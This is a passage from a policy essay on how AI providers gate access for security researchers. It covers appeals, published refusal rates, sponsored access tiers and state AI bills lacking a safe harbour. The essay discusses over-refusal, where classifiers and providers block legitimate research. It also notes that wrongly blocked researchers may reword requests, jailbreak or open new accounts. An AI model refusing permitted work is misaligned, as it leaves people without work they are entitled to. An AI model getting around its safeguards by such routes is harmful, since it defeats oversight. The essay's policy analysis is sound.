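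*Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (2026) suggests a standard "Research Use" addendum to AI providers' terms, modelled on academic software licences. It would permit genuine research, including on sensitive topics, with suitable ethical oversight. University researchers can get that oversight from an ethics board, but freelancers usually can't, so the addendum would need another condition for them, such as a promise to report flaws to the vendor first.

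Rejected applicants also need a proper appeal. Anthropic lets them reapply after seven days, which helps applicants who have since found better evidence but not those whose original evidence was good enough. The company can also narrow or withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. OpenAI may temporarily revoke a customer's access to some models when suspicious activity passes a threshold.

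In *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue*, a 2026 thread on OpenAI's community forum, a user describes losing verified access through a fault that OpenAI had confirmed. The user then failed the new check, and support staff said they couldn't change the result. One thread isn't evidence of how common this is, but it does show why somebody at the company needs the authority to correct mistakes. The provider should give a deadline and a general reason, without revealing thresholds that would help criminals avoid detection.

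Researchers who cannot appeal a block may be tempted to reword the request or open a new account. Cohen reports in *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers* that the US Copyright Office found that neither using jailbreak prompts nor creating a new account after a ban violates section 1201. Anthropic's usage policy forbids both, though the company can authorise jailbreaking. A wrongly blocked researcher could therefore lose her account for something that section 1201 does not prohibit.

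Published refusal rates would show how often such mistakes happen. Schneier and Lie call for independent audits and mandatory disclosure of aggregate performance figures. For classifiers, the useful figures would be the shares of legitimate requests blocked and harmful requests missed, broken down by type of work and level of access. A company that published only the first could improve that figure by blocking fewer requests of every kind. Independent testers should choose the test requests and keep some secret so that providers can't train their classifiers to pass.

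Independent researchers could qualify for higher tiers if they have a record of finding confirmed flaws and a sponsor to supervise them. The sponsor, such as a university or bug bounty company, could supply the managed computer and monitoring that an individual lacks. Schneier and Lie also want funded access for academic and civil-society researchers, partly because specialists in medical devices or industrial equipment know things that large software companies don't. *Sovereign by necessity?* would give priority to national agencies, infrastructure operators and incident responders. Those groups deserve priority in an emergency, but limiting access to them would exclude many of the people who find flaws in consumer products.

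Legislators could help by writing a safe harbour that covers AI-assisted research. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (disclose.io, 2026) reviewed ten state bills on advanced AI and found no such safe harbour in any of them. Four of the ten are now law, in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut. They regulate large AI developers and create no new offences for researchers, but disclose.io infers that a duty to reduce the risk of cyberattacks gives developers another reason to refuse ambiguous requests.

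The bills mostly concern disasters, with thresholds such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Bug hunting falls far below these thresholds. disclose.io worries that developers will restrict any capability that could in theory contribute to such a disaster. This is plausible but hard to prove, because providers were already refusing hacking requests before anyone drafted the bills.

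Connecticut's law has the most useful wording, because it defines a cyberattack as access that impairs data or a system and is either unauthorised or beyond what the owner granted. A test on the researcher's own router wouldn't count. But the definition only removes authorised tests from the risks a developer must plan for, so the developer can still treat them as misuse.

A proper safe harbour would need to protect both the researcher and the provider. The researcher should keep any legal protection she would have had doing the work by hand, and a provider that reasonably believed she qualified shouldn't be liable for helping her. Without protection, a provider that risks a lawsuit by helping, and nothing by refusing, will tend to refuse. The law should cover automated tools in general instead of naming particular AI systems, which change too quickly. It should also make clear that an authorised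 test remains authorised when an agent runs it without step-by-step supervision, which California's wording leaves in doubt.
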